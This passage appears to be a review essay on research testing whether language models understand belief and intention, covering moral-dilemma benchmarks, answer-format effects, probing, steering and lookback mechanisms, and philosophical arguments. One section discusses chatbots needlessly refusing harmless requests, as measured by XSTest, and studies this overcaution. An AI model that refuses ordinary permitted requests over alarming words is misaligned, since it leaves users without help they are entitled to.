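This is a good principle for judging what the chairman was *trying* to do, but less clearly for judging whether he harmed the environment *intentionally*. According to the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house poisons the people there intentionally, even though he is only trying to earn his pay. Raimondi and colleagues asked whether Bill "intentionally" caused the deaths, so a rating of 9.9 need not mean that the model mistook Bill's aim. Also asking whether Bill was trying to kill babies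 would show whether a model distinguishes what he was trying to do from what he did intentionally.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Many people also think it is worse to use harm as a means to a good end than to cause it as a side effect. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill several workers. If someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one person, that death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. If someone instead pushes a large man in front of the trolley to stop it, the harm to him is a means, because the plan would fail without him. The person who pushes him intends at least for the trolley to hit him.

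Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 50 scenarios that vary this factor, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the character acted or merely failed to stop somebody else. This gave eight versions of each scenario, or 400 items. For ten of the scenarios, they asked 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 whether the act was permissible and whether the character intended the harm.

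People gave higher intention ratings and lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had the larger effect on both ratings. GPT-4 and Claude showed the same pattern. Whether the character acted or failed to act made no clear difference to people or to the models.

The two models matched people's ratings more closely on permissibility than on intention. They also agreed with each other more on permissibility (a correlation of 0.63) than on intention (0.30). When asked about intention, they often took no position or chose the lowest rating. Their permissibility ratings may therefore not depend on intention in the way that people's do.

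The models' low ratings may have been reasonable, though. In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates a park, closing it for a while and disappointing the residents. The version labelled "means" states that the renovation requires this. But while Noor needs the park closed, the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve it. By the usual standard, their disappointment is a side effect in both versions, and a reader could reasonably deny that Noor intended it. GPT-4 had trouble keeping means and side effects apart when it wrote the scenarios, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately. The harms were also mild, which may help explain the small effects.

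*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same university, used a set of expert-written stories from 24 papers in psychology and philosophy, made up of 62 moral dilemmas and 144 stories about causes. In one of the causal stories, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it when Billy climbs on, although he is not allowed to, and it breaks. People tend to name Billy as the cause even though it took both children's weight to break the horse, so their judgement of cause includes some judgement of who was in the wrong.

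For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. If between 40% and 60% said yes, the researchers classed the story as ambiguous. Of the models tested, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but it matched the human answer (yes, no or ambiguous) on only 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones.

For the moral stories, that level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 and a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. On the stories where people agreed, GPT-4 did better than chance at separating the acts they found permissible from those they did not. Agreement with people is a poor measure of moral understanding when people disagree with each other, and the researchers do not call it accuracy.

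Nie and colleagues' more useful analysis estimates how much each feature of a story changes the answer. People more readily accepted harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this pattern. GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT did find harm much more acceptable when it was inevitable. GPT-4's result on side effects seems to conflict with what Fränken and colleagues found for GPT-4. The methods may explain the difference. Nie and colleagues mostly compared different stories, which also varied in other ways, while Fränken and colleagues compared versions of the same scenario, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

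GPT-4 disagreed with people even about stories it had read correctly. Nie and colleagues checked its explanations for ten moral stories and ten causal ones on which it had disagreed, and found none that got the facts wrong. The larger models seemed to apply a fixed principle, usually a passive one, whatever the circumstances. After seeing examples, an older version of GPT-3.5 also named the relevant feature of a moral story 70.9% of the time. Like GPT-4o with the mouldy chips, these models identified the relevant fact more easily than they gave it the weight that people do.

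### Verdicts that depend on the answer format

A change in a model's verdict is informative only if the verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this stability with dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the model chooses which outcome is better. The groups differ in features such as age, number and whether they were crossing legally. Nobody's intention varies, so the experiment doesn't directly test how models use intention.

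Earlier work on dilemmas about whom to save had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the small Llama 2 chat model chose each about half the time. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" on the same 50,000 dilemmas, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences about whom to save almost entirely reversed. Swapping which outcome was called "Case 1" also changed the results substantially.

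This happened partly because the earlier dilemmas were unbalanced. Suppose the elderly die more often in the second option than in the first. A model that always picks the second option will seem to care less about old people, and one that always picks the first will seem to care more. When the researchers balanced the options, some of the models' supposed preferences disappeared. In simpler cases, with no conflict between values, accuracy was high across the different formats.

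When a test uses only one answer format, unstable answers can look like a failure to use intention. Suppose a researcher asks about Cindy with the options "(A) She deserves punishment" and "(B) She does not". A model that always picks "(B)" will say she doesn't deserve punishment in all four versions. If the researcher swaps the labels, the same model will say she does deserve it every time. But if a model judges the accident and the intended harm alike, and its judgment stays the same after the swap, the labels can't be responsible.

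A researcher can guard against this by presenting every version of the story in several formats and comparing verdicts only within each format. A model uses intention if it judges intended harm more harshly than the accident in every format, even if its verdicts are harsher overall in some formats. The paired scenarios about Bill and Noor keep the question and scale the same within each comparison, so a fixed preference for high numbers would raise both ratings without changing the difference between them, unless the ratings reached the top of the scale.

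Telling a model who is answering can also change its moral judgements. Nie and colleagues began their questions to GPT-3.5 with descriptions of different people. Agreement with human moral judgements ranged from 18.5% with the worst description to 37.1% with the best, while agreement on judgements about causes changed much less. Adding only "James is a consequentialist" raised agreement on the moral stories by eight percentage points. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so closer agreement with people on these dilemmas need not mean that the model gave more weight to intention.

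### Requests that only sound harmful

Chatbots also have to judge the intentions of the people who use them. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, and a chatbot that refuses has reacted to the word "kill". XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures such needless refusals with 250 safe requests. It also includes 200 unsafe requests to identify models that avoid needless refusals by answering everything.

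A needless refusal of this kind resembles GPT-4o-mini's rating of the man who shaved an elder, since in both cases the model responds to an alarming word and misses the harmless purpose. But in the Python example, the model mainly has to know what the phrase means. Given that meaning, the request is harmless whoever makes it, so the user's intention hardly matters.

A test of whether a model uses intention to judge harm must keep the request the same and change only what the user has revealed about their purpose. For example, a user might ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous after mentioning a toddler who gets into cupboards, or after describing a plan to get revenge on a flatmate. A model that answers both requests, or refuses both, has not taken the difference in purpose into account.

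Even then, a refusal doesn't prove that the model misjudged the user. The cocktail story establishes what Cindy thought, but a user who mentions a toddler may be lying. A developer might reasonably train a model to refuse some requests even when the user is probably honest, because the rare dishonest user could do great harm. The model could then judge the user's intention correctly and still refuse because of the risk. Asking it separately what the user most likely wants would show whether it misread the user or followed a cautious policy.

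### Telling a lie from an honest mistake

The four-way design also works for deception, with the truth of a statement replacing the outcome. Suppose Nina, a shop assistant, tells a customer that a phone is waterproof.

| | The phone is waterproof | The phone is not waterproof |
|---|---|---|
| **Nina believes that it is** | Honest and true | Honest mistake |
| **Nina believes that it is not** | Meant to deceive, but true | Lie |

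She says the same words in all four versions. On the traditional definition, she lies in both versions in the bottom row, provided she wants the customer to believe her. One of these, in which the phone happens to be waterproof, has the same structure as Sartre's story about the prisoner and the cemetery. Some philosophers would call that a failed attempt to lie, so the honest mistake and the ordinary lie make the clearest comparison. In both, the customer hears the same false statement and goes home with the same unsuitable phone.

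The Strange Stories include lies and a misunderstanding, but in separate stories with different plots, so a model can tell them apart by recognising a familiar kind of plot. Two versions of Nina's story could differ by only one sentence, which says either that she has read the manufacturer's warning about water or that it arrived while she was on holiday and nobody has told her. If the story doesn't state what she believes, a model would have to infer it from what she has read. GPT-4 missed a similar step when Anna looked at the transparent container of ice cream.

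GPT-4o often treated people as though they knew hidden facts. A model that does this would judge that Nina lied when she was only mistaken. Llama 2 treated people as ignorant of those facts, which would lead a model to judge Nina innocent even when she had read the warning. Each habit gives the right answer in one version, so a test would have to give credit only when a model gets both versions right.

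Whether Nina lied and whether she deserves blame should be separate questions. If she had left the warning unread on her desk for a week, she would be careless but not a liar. A model that blamed her for the customer's ruined phone might be judging her carelessness correctly, so only its answer about lying would show whether it had mistaken carelessness for an intention to deceive.

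## Evidence from inside the models

A model could get both versions of Nina's story right by following some pattern in the wording that nobody thought to test for. Researchers can also look at how a model arrives at its answer if they can download it. A model processes text in stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A model that always names the marble's old place in the Sally-Anne story can do so without keeping track of what Sally saw. If the answer does depend on what she saw, something in the activations should differ between a story in which she sees the marble move and one in which she doesn't, and changing it should change the answer.

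Researchers can look for this record by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the model's activations, such as whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and then testing it on new stories. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because activations also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer.

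In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running and check whether its answer changes. This is stronger evidence, because if a specific change produces the answer they predicted, those activations help cause the answer. A crude enough change will disrupt any model, so a good experiment also tests random changes for comparison.

### Reading a character's view from the activations

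In one story from the BigToM collection, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. The story then states either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. For *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories like this one, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was true.

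The researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

Noor will agree with "almond milk" if she saw the swap and with "oat milk" if she didn't, so a probe that could detect only whether the statement was true, or only whether she saw the swap, would do no better than chance. Such a simple probe is also poor at combining the two facts itself, so that figure means the model had probably combined them already. But a model could do this by following a rule about words, such as taking the first milk if the text contains "does not see" and the second otherwise.

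*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes of even the smallest model's activations predicted with 95% accuracy whether the statement was true. Accuracy in predicting the character's view was about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only about 60% for a Pythia of similar size. Training a smaller model to follow instructions raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

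To check that the probes were not just fitting noise, the researchers also trained them on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the models' representations of beliefs are structured and not the result of spurious correlations. The check shows that the probes had found a real pattern in the activations, but that pattern could still reflect words that correlate with Noor's belief rather than the belief itself.

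They then tested four changes to the prompts: putting ten random tokens before the statement, adding a second statement from an unrelated story, specifying that the statement was about the end of the story, and stating what Noor believed at the start. The first three generally made the character's view harder to read from the activations, though none of them changes the right answer. Probes for the truth of the statement stayed at about 95% accuracy or above. The fourth change made the character's view easier to read, but it also reveals the answer in the false-belief stories.

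### Steering the answers

Both groups then altered the models' activations. Zhu and colleagues pushed them in the direction their probes associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Bortoletto and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the activations while the model answered. The table shows accuracy on questions about what the character believes. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right.

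| Model | Study | | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Zhu and colleagues | Before | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| | | After | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Zhu and colleagues | Before | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| | | After | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Bortoletto and colleagues | Before | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| | | After | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Bortoletto and colleagues | Before | 69% | 75% | 56% |
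| | | After | 92% | 97% | 89% |

Random pushes hardly changed the scores of Mistral and DeepSeek, so the direction of the push mattered. But DeepSeek's result was mostly a trade-off. It got more false beliefs right and more true beliefs wrong, much as o3-mini did at high effort, and the number of scenarios it solved in both versions barely rose. Mistral did solve more scenarios in both versions, which suggests that it had information about Noor's view that it wasn't using. The directions that Zhu and colleagues found with belief questions also helped a little when the question was what Noor would do, with Mistral's score on the false-belief versions rising from 30% to 40%.

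The Llama 2 chat models improved on both true and false beliefs, so treating characters as mistaken more often can't explain their gains. Bortoletto and colleagues think they have isolated the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But they built it from right and wrong answers, so it may represent something more general, such as whether a statement fits the story. Scores also improved on control stories that require no perspective-taking, where the event changes nothing (a musician starts playing while Noor makes the coffee).

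### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Probes and steering show that some information matters, but not how the model arrives at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model gets from a story to an answer. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 80 layers, reaches the answer "beer" in four steps.

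1. It numbers the people, containers and drinks in order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first container and the cup the second. These numbers are in the activations for the names and containers in about layers 20 to 34.
2. It attaches the numbers to the drinks. By layers 33 to 38, the activations for "beer" include a tag that means "first character, first container", along with the drink's own number, "first drink". "Coffee" has a matching set of seconds.
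3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of "first character" and "first container" reach the last token before the answer. They match the tag on "beer", so the model retrieves the number stored there, "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that number to fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It works like a cloakroom tag, with one half left on the coat and the other used to find it later. When asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model finds no matching tag and answers "unknown".

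The best evidence for this account comes from an intervention. The researchers took a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, and a story with different drinks whose answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already retrieved that word by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those activations encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story was beer. The result held consistently over 80 pairs of stories, and it is hard to see how a loose association between words could produce it.

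The same four steps would also answer "What did Bob pour into the bottle?", which has nothing to do with belief. Belief becomes relevant when the researchers add "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Bob now knows about the coffee, so the right answer about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

The model forms a record of who can see whom at that sentence, and a further lookback brings this information to the question between layers 24 and 31. The researchers tested this with a story in which Bob couldn't observe Carla. Copying in the activations for the new sentence from layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. The evidence on what the lookback retrieves is preliminary, but it suggests that the model retrieves Carla's number, which would let it look up her drink when answering the question about Bob.

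The largest Llama 3.1 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 work the same way. The task is easier than it sounds, though, because the prompt states that a character forms a belief only by doing or observing something, the principle that GPT-4 seemed to miss with the transparent ice-cream container. The characters also never hold false beliefs, only correct ones or none. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models could consistently answer the questions that depended on who could see whom.

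BigToM includes false beliefs, and Llama 3 seems to use similar lookbacks there, though it stores some of the information in a different part of its activations. Prakash and colleagues rightly call these results preliminary.

### One store for beliefs and facts

In a false-belief story, a model has to keep what a character believes separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this in open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They used very short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red.

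They found one part of the activations that holds a colour and another that selects which colour to report. Copying the first part from a text with a different colour changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so the stored colour has no label marking it as a belief or a fact. The second part acts when the model reaches the question. Replacing it with the same part from another text switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the real one, without bringing in a colour from the other text.

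In other texts, the models had to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think it is blue. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. The models also store an inferred colour in largely the same place as a stated one. In the base models, an intervention developed on either stated or inferred beliefs worked on the other kind at 74% to 97% of full strength.

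Every text of this kind contains two colours, so a model can't just copy the only colour mentioned. The order of the events also varies, so always naming the last colour doesn't work either. The order mattered for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 87% overall but did 28 points better in one order than in the other.

According to Steele and colleagues, a companion paper shows that models use the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and how things used to be. If so, the mechanism represents versions of the world, and a person's belief is one of them. Some components of Qwen2.5 respond to outdated photographs as well as to false beliefs, which fits this explanation well.

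### Damaging a few parameters

Researchers can also alter a model's parameters, which, unlike its activations, stay fixed while it reads. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affected a model's errors on false-belief tasks and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text. They replaced the selected parameters, at most 0.005% of the total, with an average value, then tested the models on Kosinski's stories, including his true-belief controls.

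| Model | False label | Character looks inside | Average of all eight story types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% to 32% | 42% to 50% | 62% to 49% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% to 96% | 41% to 17% | 61% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% to 25% | 80% to 53% | 67% to 43% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74% to 73% | 51% to 41% | 62% to 63% |

Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect, so these few clearly matter. The drops in performance are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried overwriting different numbers of parameters in each model and reported the most harmful result.

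The damage extended beyond theory of mind. Most of the altered models also got worse at repeating a text word for word and at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The altered parameters affect how the models keep track of word order, and a model that loses track of which words belong together will make mistakes on many tasks, including theory-of-mind tests. Jamba, which handles word order differently, was not vulnerable in this way.

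The averages also hide a pattern in the first two rows of the table. Llama 3 got worse when the character had been misled by the label and slightly better when the character had looked inside. The version trained to follow instructions did the opposite. In these two models, the damage seems to have changed how likely they were to name the contents rather than the label. A general loss of the ability to track word order explains the results at least as well as the account in a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, which presents the study as showing how models form internal "beliefs".

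### Would the mechanism cope with a glass bottle?

All five studies include edits that change the right answer, such as replacing "sees" with "does not see", but none includes a transparent container. In nearly every case the text states what the character sees, so the model does not have to infer it, as GPT-4 failed to do with transparent containers. The studies therefore explain how some models use information about what a character has seen, but not why others fail to infer that information.

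Prakash and colleagues' method could help with this, although they analysed only stories that the models answered correctly. Suppose Bob fills a glass bottle with beer in front of Carla, and a model answers that Carla doesn't know what is in it. Researchers could copy in the activations from a sentence stating that Carla can observe Bob. If the answer changed to "beer", the model would be able to use such information but would have failed to infer from "glass" that Carla can see the beer. This test would do internally what the SCALPEL experiment does by adding a sentence, without changing the story's wording.

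A mechanism that passed this test would rule out cruder explanations, such as a rule that the character is always wrong, but it would not show that the model applies what it has worked out. GPT-4o could report that Mary was unaware of the mould and still judge her as if she had known. Someone who grasps what a belief is also expects it to affect what a person does and what they can be blamed for, and there is little evidence from inside the models that they make this connection. Steele and colleagues didn't test predictions of behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues found directions that improved such predictions only modestly.

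The objection that the parts are general-purpose is weaker, because people also use ordinary memory to remember where Sally put her marble. The more important question is whether the same internal state affects all the answers that should depend on what Sally believes.

### Looking for intention

Researchers know much less about how models represent intention. Bortoletto and colleagues studied only beliefs but suggest that others could adapt their method to desires and intentions. Researchers have started to look for these in the activations of Llama models, but nobody seems to have traced how a model gets from a character's behaviour to their aim, the way Prakash and colleagues did for belief.

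Raimondi and colleagues came closest to intervening on judgements of intention, in their work on the side-effect effect. They found that copying activations from a base model into its fine-tuned version at a few layers was enough to remove the gap between ratings of harmful and helpful side effects. This shows where in the model the gap arises, but not that those layers represent what Bill was trying to do. The base models' ratings hardly depended on the story, so copying in their activations may have just made the fine-tuned models less responsive to it.

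In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) identify the parts of a model most involved in theory-of-mind tasks and ask whether it also uses them for pragmatic reasoning. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with hints and irony. They report evidence that the two are integrated, but the shared parts could also be doing something that both kinds of task need, such as keeping track of who said what.

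A direct test would have to separate intention from belief. Nina's story doesn't, because its versions differ in what she believes. A different story could have Anna know where both the scissors and the tape are. In one version, she opens a drawer, sees the scissors, leaves them there and keeps searching, so she is probably looking for the tape. In the other, she leaves the tape and is probably looking for the scissors. Researchers could copy activations from one version to the other and look for a place in the model where this changes the answer about what Anna is trying to find but not the answers about where she believes things are. Models often get such stories wrong, so the experiment would first need one that reliably gets them right.

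## What passing or failing can prove about a concept

Even if a future model got every altered story right, including the one about the flower on the suitcase, people could still disagree about whether it understands belief and intention or only gives the answers that someone who understood them would give. Part of that disagreement doesn't depend on any model's score.

### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski's first preprint offered two explanations for GPT-3.5's success. Something like theory of mind may have developed in the model as a by-product of learning language, or the model may have exploited patterns in language that nobody knew about. Simple word counts could not explain the success, because the model rarely gave the right answers when he shuffled the words of a story. If a machine can pass these tests without theory of mind, perhaps people can too, and psychologists would have to re-examine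 decades of research.

In the dilemma that Ullman paraphrases, anyone who accepts the tests must concede that the models have theory of mind, and anyone who denies that they have it may have to scrap the tests. He first replied that the models don't really pass, as the altered stories show. He expected later models to pass those too, so he also argued that the dilemma is false because a test can be valid for children and not for machines.

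A test often measures an ability only in subjects who can't pass it some other way. An eye chart, for example, measures eyesight only in people who haven't memorised it. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches the dot on their own forehead seems to recognise the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

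*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. A few questions are enough to test people because those who misunderstand a concept tend to make familiar mistakes, which good questions can reveal. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, three-year-olds fail because they name the marble's real location. The test's designers had little reason to worry that a child might pass by having read thousands of similar stories and learned that a character in them is usually mistaken, but a language model might pass this way.

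### Judging by the process behind the answer

Ullman's defence depends on the idea that people judge a mind by how it produces its answers as well as by the answers. It would be rude to ignore a shop assistant who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording of the same words played by a sensor at the shop door.

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made the classic argument that sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence. He imagines every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. Programmers pick out all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence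 of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block's argument need not reflect prejudice against unfamiliar minds. He also imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of process, replaying stored answers, and leaves open how many others would count as intelligent.

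Nobody could build the machine as described. Block considers an estimate that it would have to store 10^1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

That is a fair reply, but it limits what the argument shows about language models. They can't store an answer to every possible story, and they can answer new ones. A more realistic worry is a hybrid that Block mentions, which stores fewer conversations and uses tricks for everything else. It would have gaps, so a wide enough range of new stories should expose it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that even the original machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Whether or not that is right, behaviour can reveal a lot about how real machines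 work.

Kosinski responds to a related argument, John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand language either. Kosinski agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks he is more like a single neuron than a whole network. If tiny rooms like this replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and did the same jobs, the whole should still understand Chinese. Kosinski reasons that theory of mind must therefore emerge somewhere between one such neuron and the full replica, and leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point. The replica argument shows that a system can understand things its parts do not. It doesn't answer Block, who objects to how his machine gets its replies, not to how simple its parts are.

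### What would change a sceptic's mind

Ullman's position could become impossible to disprove. If a model fails, the sceptic concludes that it lacks theory of mind, and if it passes, the sceptic can say that it passed in the wrong way.

There is good reason to distrust some improvements, though. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which developers keep updating a commercial model on the questions it got wrong. They compare this to a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table, to which each missed problem is added. Its scores rise, but it never learns to multiply. A sceptic who suspects training away may be right, but could use the same suspicion to dismiss every improvement.

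The best answer to the charge that the sceptic's view is immune to evidence is that it is a claim about a process, which researchers can investigate. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed, because a fixed model can't have learned from stories written after its release. Researchers can also examine a model's internals, as Sahin and colleagues did to find out whether a model was using circuits specialised for reasoning about other minds, memorised stories or something more general. Ullman doesn't rule out theory of mind in machines either, since he believes that silicon could in principle replicate any human mental ability, and he points to existing programs that try to capture this one.

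That answer works only if sceptics state in advance which findings would count. Pang and colleagues partly do this. Before anyone credits models with theory of mind, they want converging evidence and success on tasks with radically different patterns, rather than the same pattern with new details.

Their more specific proposals are less convincing. If a model misjudged what a character believes about a transparent container, they would treat this as a sign that developers had trained it on such tests, but people also misjudge characters' beliefs in stories about moved objects. If an older model improved greatly without any change to its parameters, they would take this as evidence that patterns in the training text explain its score. But a model that already had the ability and wasn't using it could improve in the same way. A result can settle the dispute only if the two sides predict different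 results.

Ullman also recommends presuming strongly that models lack theory of mind, because people are quick to see minds where there are none. This tendency is a good reason to distrust one's impression of a chatbot after a friendly conversation, but a weaker reason to discount a score on a controlled test, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

### How much one failure should count

Ullman argues that one telling failure can outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its average score would be about 99%, but it may only have memorised the times tables, and the failure suggests that it hasn't learned a general method.

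The argument is sound as far as it goes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one machine has learned to multiply but gets 10% of long problems wrong, and another has only memorised the times tables. Both will get 5 × 5 right, so that answer doesn't distinguish them. On 213 × 261, the first machine fails 10% of the time and the second almost always, so the memoriser is about ten times as likely to fail.

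By the same reasoning, one success that is unlikely to be luck can outweigh many failures that are easy to make. A machine that correctly answers a multiplication problem with 55,593 has almost certainly done the multiplication, because it would be very unlikely to guess that number. Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh average success rates doesn't account for such successes.

Stories about belief usually have two possible answers, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. If someone who understands the story gets it right 90% of the time, a correct answer is only 1.8 times as likely from that person as from someone who guesses. Ten correct answers in a row are about 350 times as likely. Strong evidence therefore requires a series of correct answers on stories where the known shortcuts give wrong ones.

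The kind of mistake also helps show whether someone understands a concept. If a person multiplies 213 by 261 in their head and gets 55,493, the error suggests that they used a sound method but forgot to carry a digit. An answer of 25 would suggest that they did not have a sound method. GPT-3.5's mistakes on Ullman's belief questions were more like the second kind, since it kept giving the original story's answer with great confidence.

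Kosinski objects that a model's failure on some tasks doesn't prove it lacks theory of mind, just as finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. He adds that even well-designed experiments can't prove this. Both points are correct, but Ullman's example is about what kind of method explains the model's successes, and counting passed and failed tasks doesn't answer that. Experiments also can't prove that three-year-olds have no understanding of false belief, but psychologists still treat consistent failure as evidence that they don't.

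*Understanding Large Language Models* objects, more convincingly, that some failures would show a model has no theory of mind only if theory of mind were all or nothing, and in people it comes in degrees. A child who can multiply two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones has learned something about multiplication. Failing on 213 × 261 shows that the machine doesn't have a reliable general method, but it might still have part of one.

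### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that passing or failing a single test doesn't prove whether an ability is present.

Kosinski's example is an intelligence-test question that poor children got wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. The question was meant to measure reasoning, but it also depended on a word that richer children were more likely to know.

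The distinction is easy to abuse because anyone can explain away a failure by claiming a hidden competence. That claim becomes testable when the person making it names the obstacle and predicts that removing it will fix the answer. For the regatta question, this means explaining the word and asking again. The explanation should not give away the answer, which was the problem with telling GPT-4 that Anna recognised the ice cream.

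Block points out that claims about competence also tend to be claims about process. Linguists say that people can understand sentences of any length, although boredom, limited memory and death prevent this in practice. This claim separates the part of the mind that handles language from the parts that limit its use. Someone who defends a model by saying that it has theory of mind but something interfered is therefore usually relying on an account of how the model works, and needs evidence for that account.

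A fair test holds models and people to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. A researcher might expect near-perfect answers from a model while dismissing people's errors as lapses of attention. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that test conditions may also differ, since people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question without any of these.

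If one telling failure were enough to show that a model doesn't understand belief, people's mistakes on the glass-cabinet story would show that they don't either. A sceptic can fairly reply that we have plenty of other evidence that people understand belief. But that reply relies on evidence beyond a single test, so the model's other results have to count too.

### Matching human answers or human computations

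Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having theory of mind". Under the first, a model has it if it gives the answers people give about what others think and want. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the same computations as people. A stricter version of the second meaning also requires these computations to work like a theory. They must represent how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use this to work back from what someone did to the beliefs and desires that explain it.

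Many conflicting claims about theory of mind in language models can both be right because they concern different things. Researchers who report that models have theory of mind have mostly shown that the models' answers match people's. Those who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the models' computations differ from people's.

Hu and colleagues prefer to define theory of mind by its computations, partly because nobody could list all the behaviour it makes possible. But researchers disagree about which computations people use, so it is hard to tell whether a model uses the same ones. People may use something like a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

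Requiring a model to use the same computations as people also seems too strict. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls this kind of demand "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method. We should judge the method by how general and flexible it is. Block's Martian example supports the same conclusion.

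In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues recommend a test called AGENT, which can show a model someone saving effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The model must then apply the same principle to someone who goes through a hole in a barrier. This tests whether the model can generalise the principle, and it could pass using a method that no human uses.

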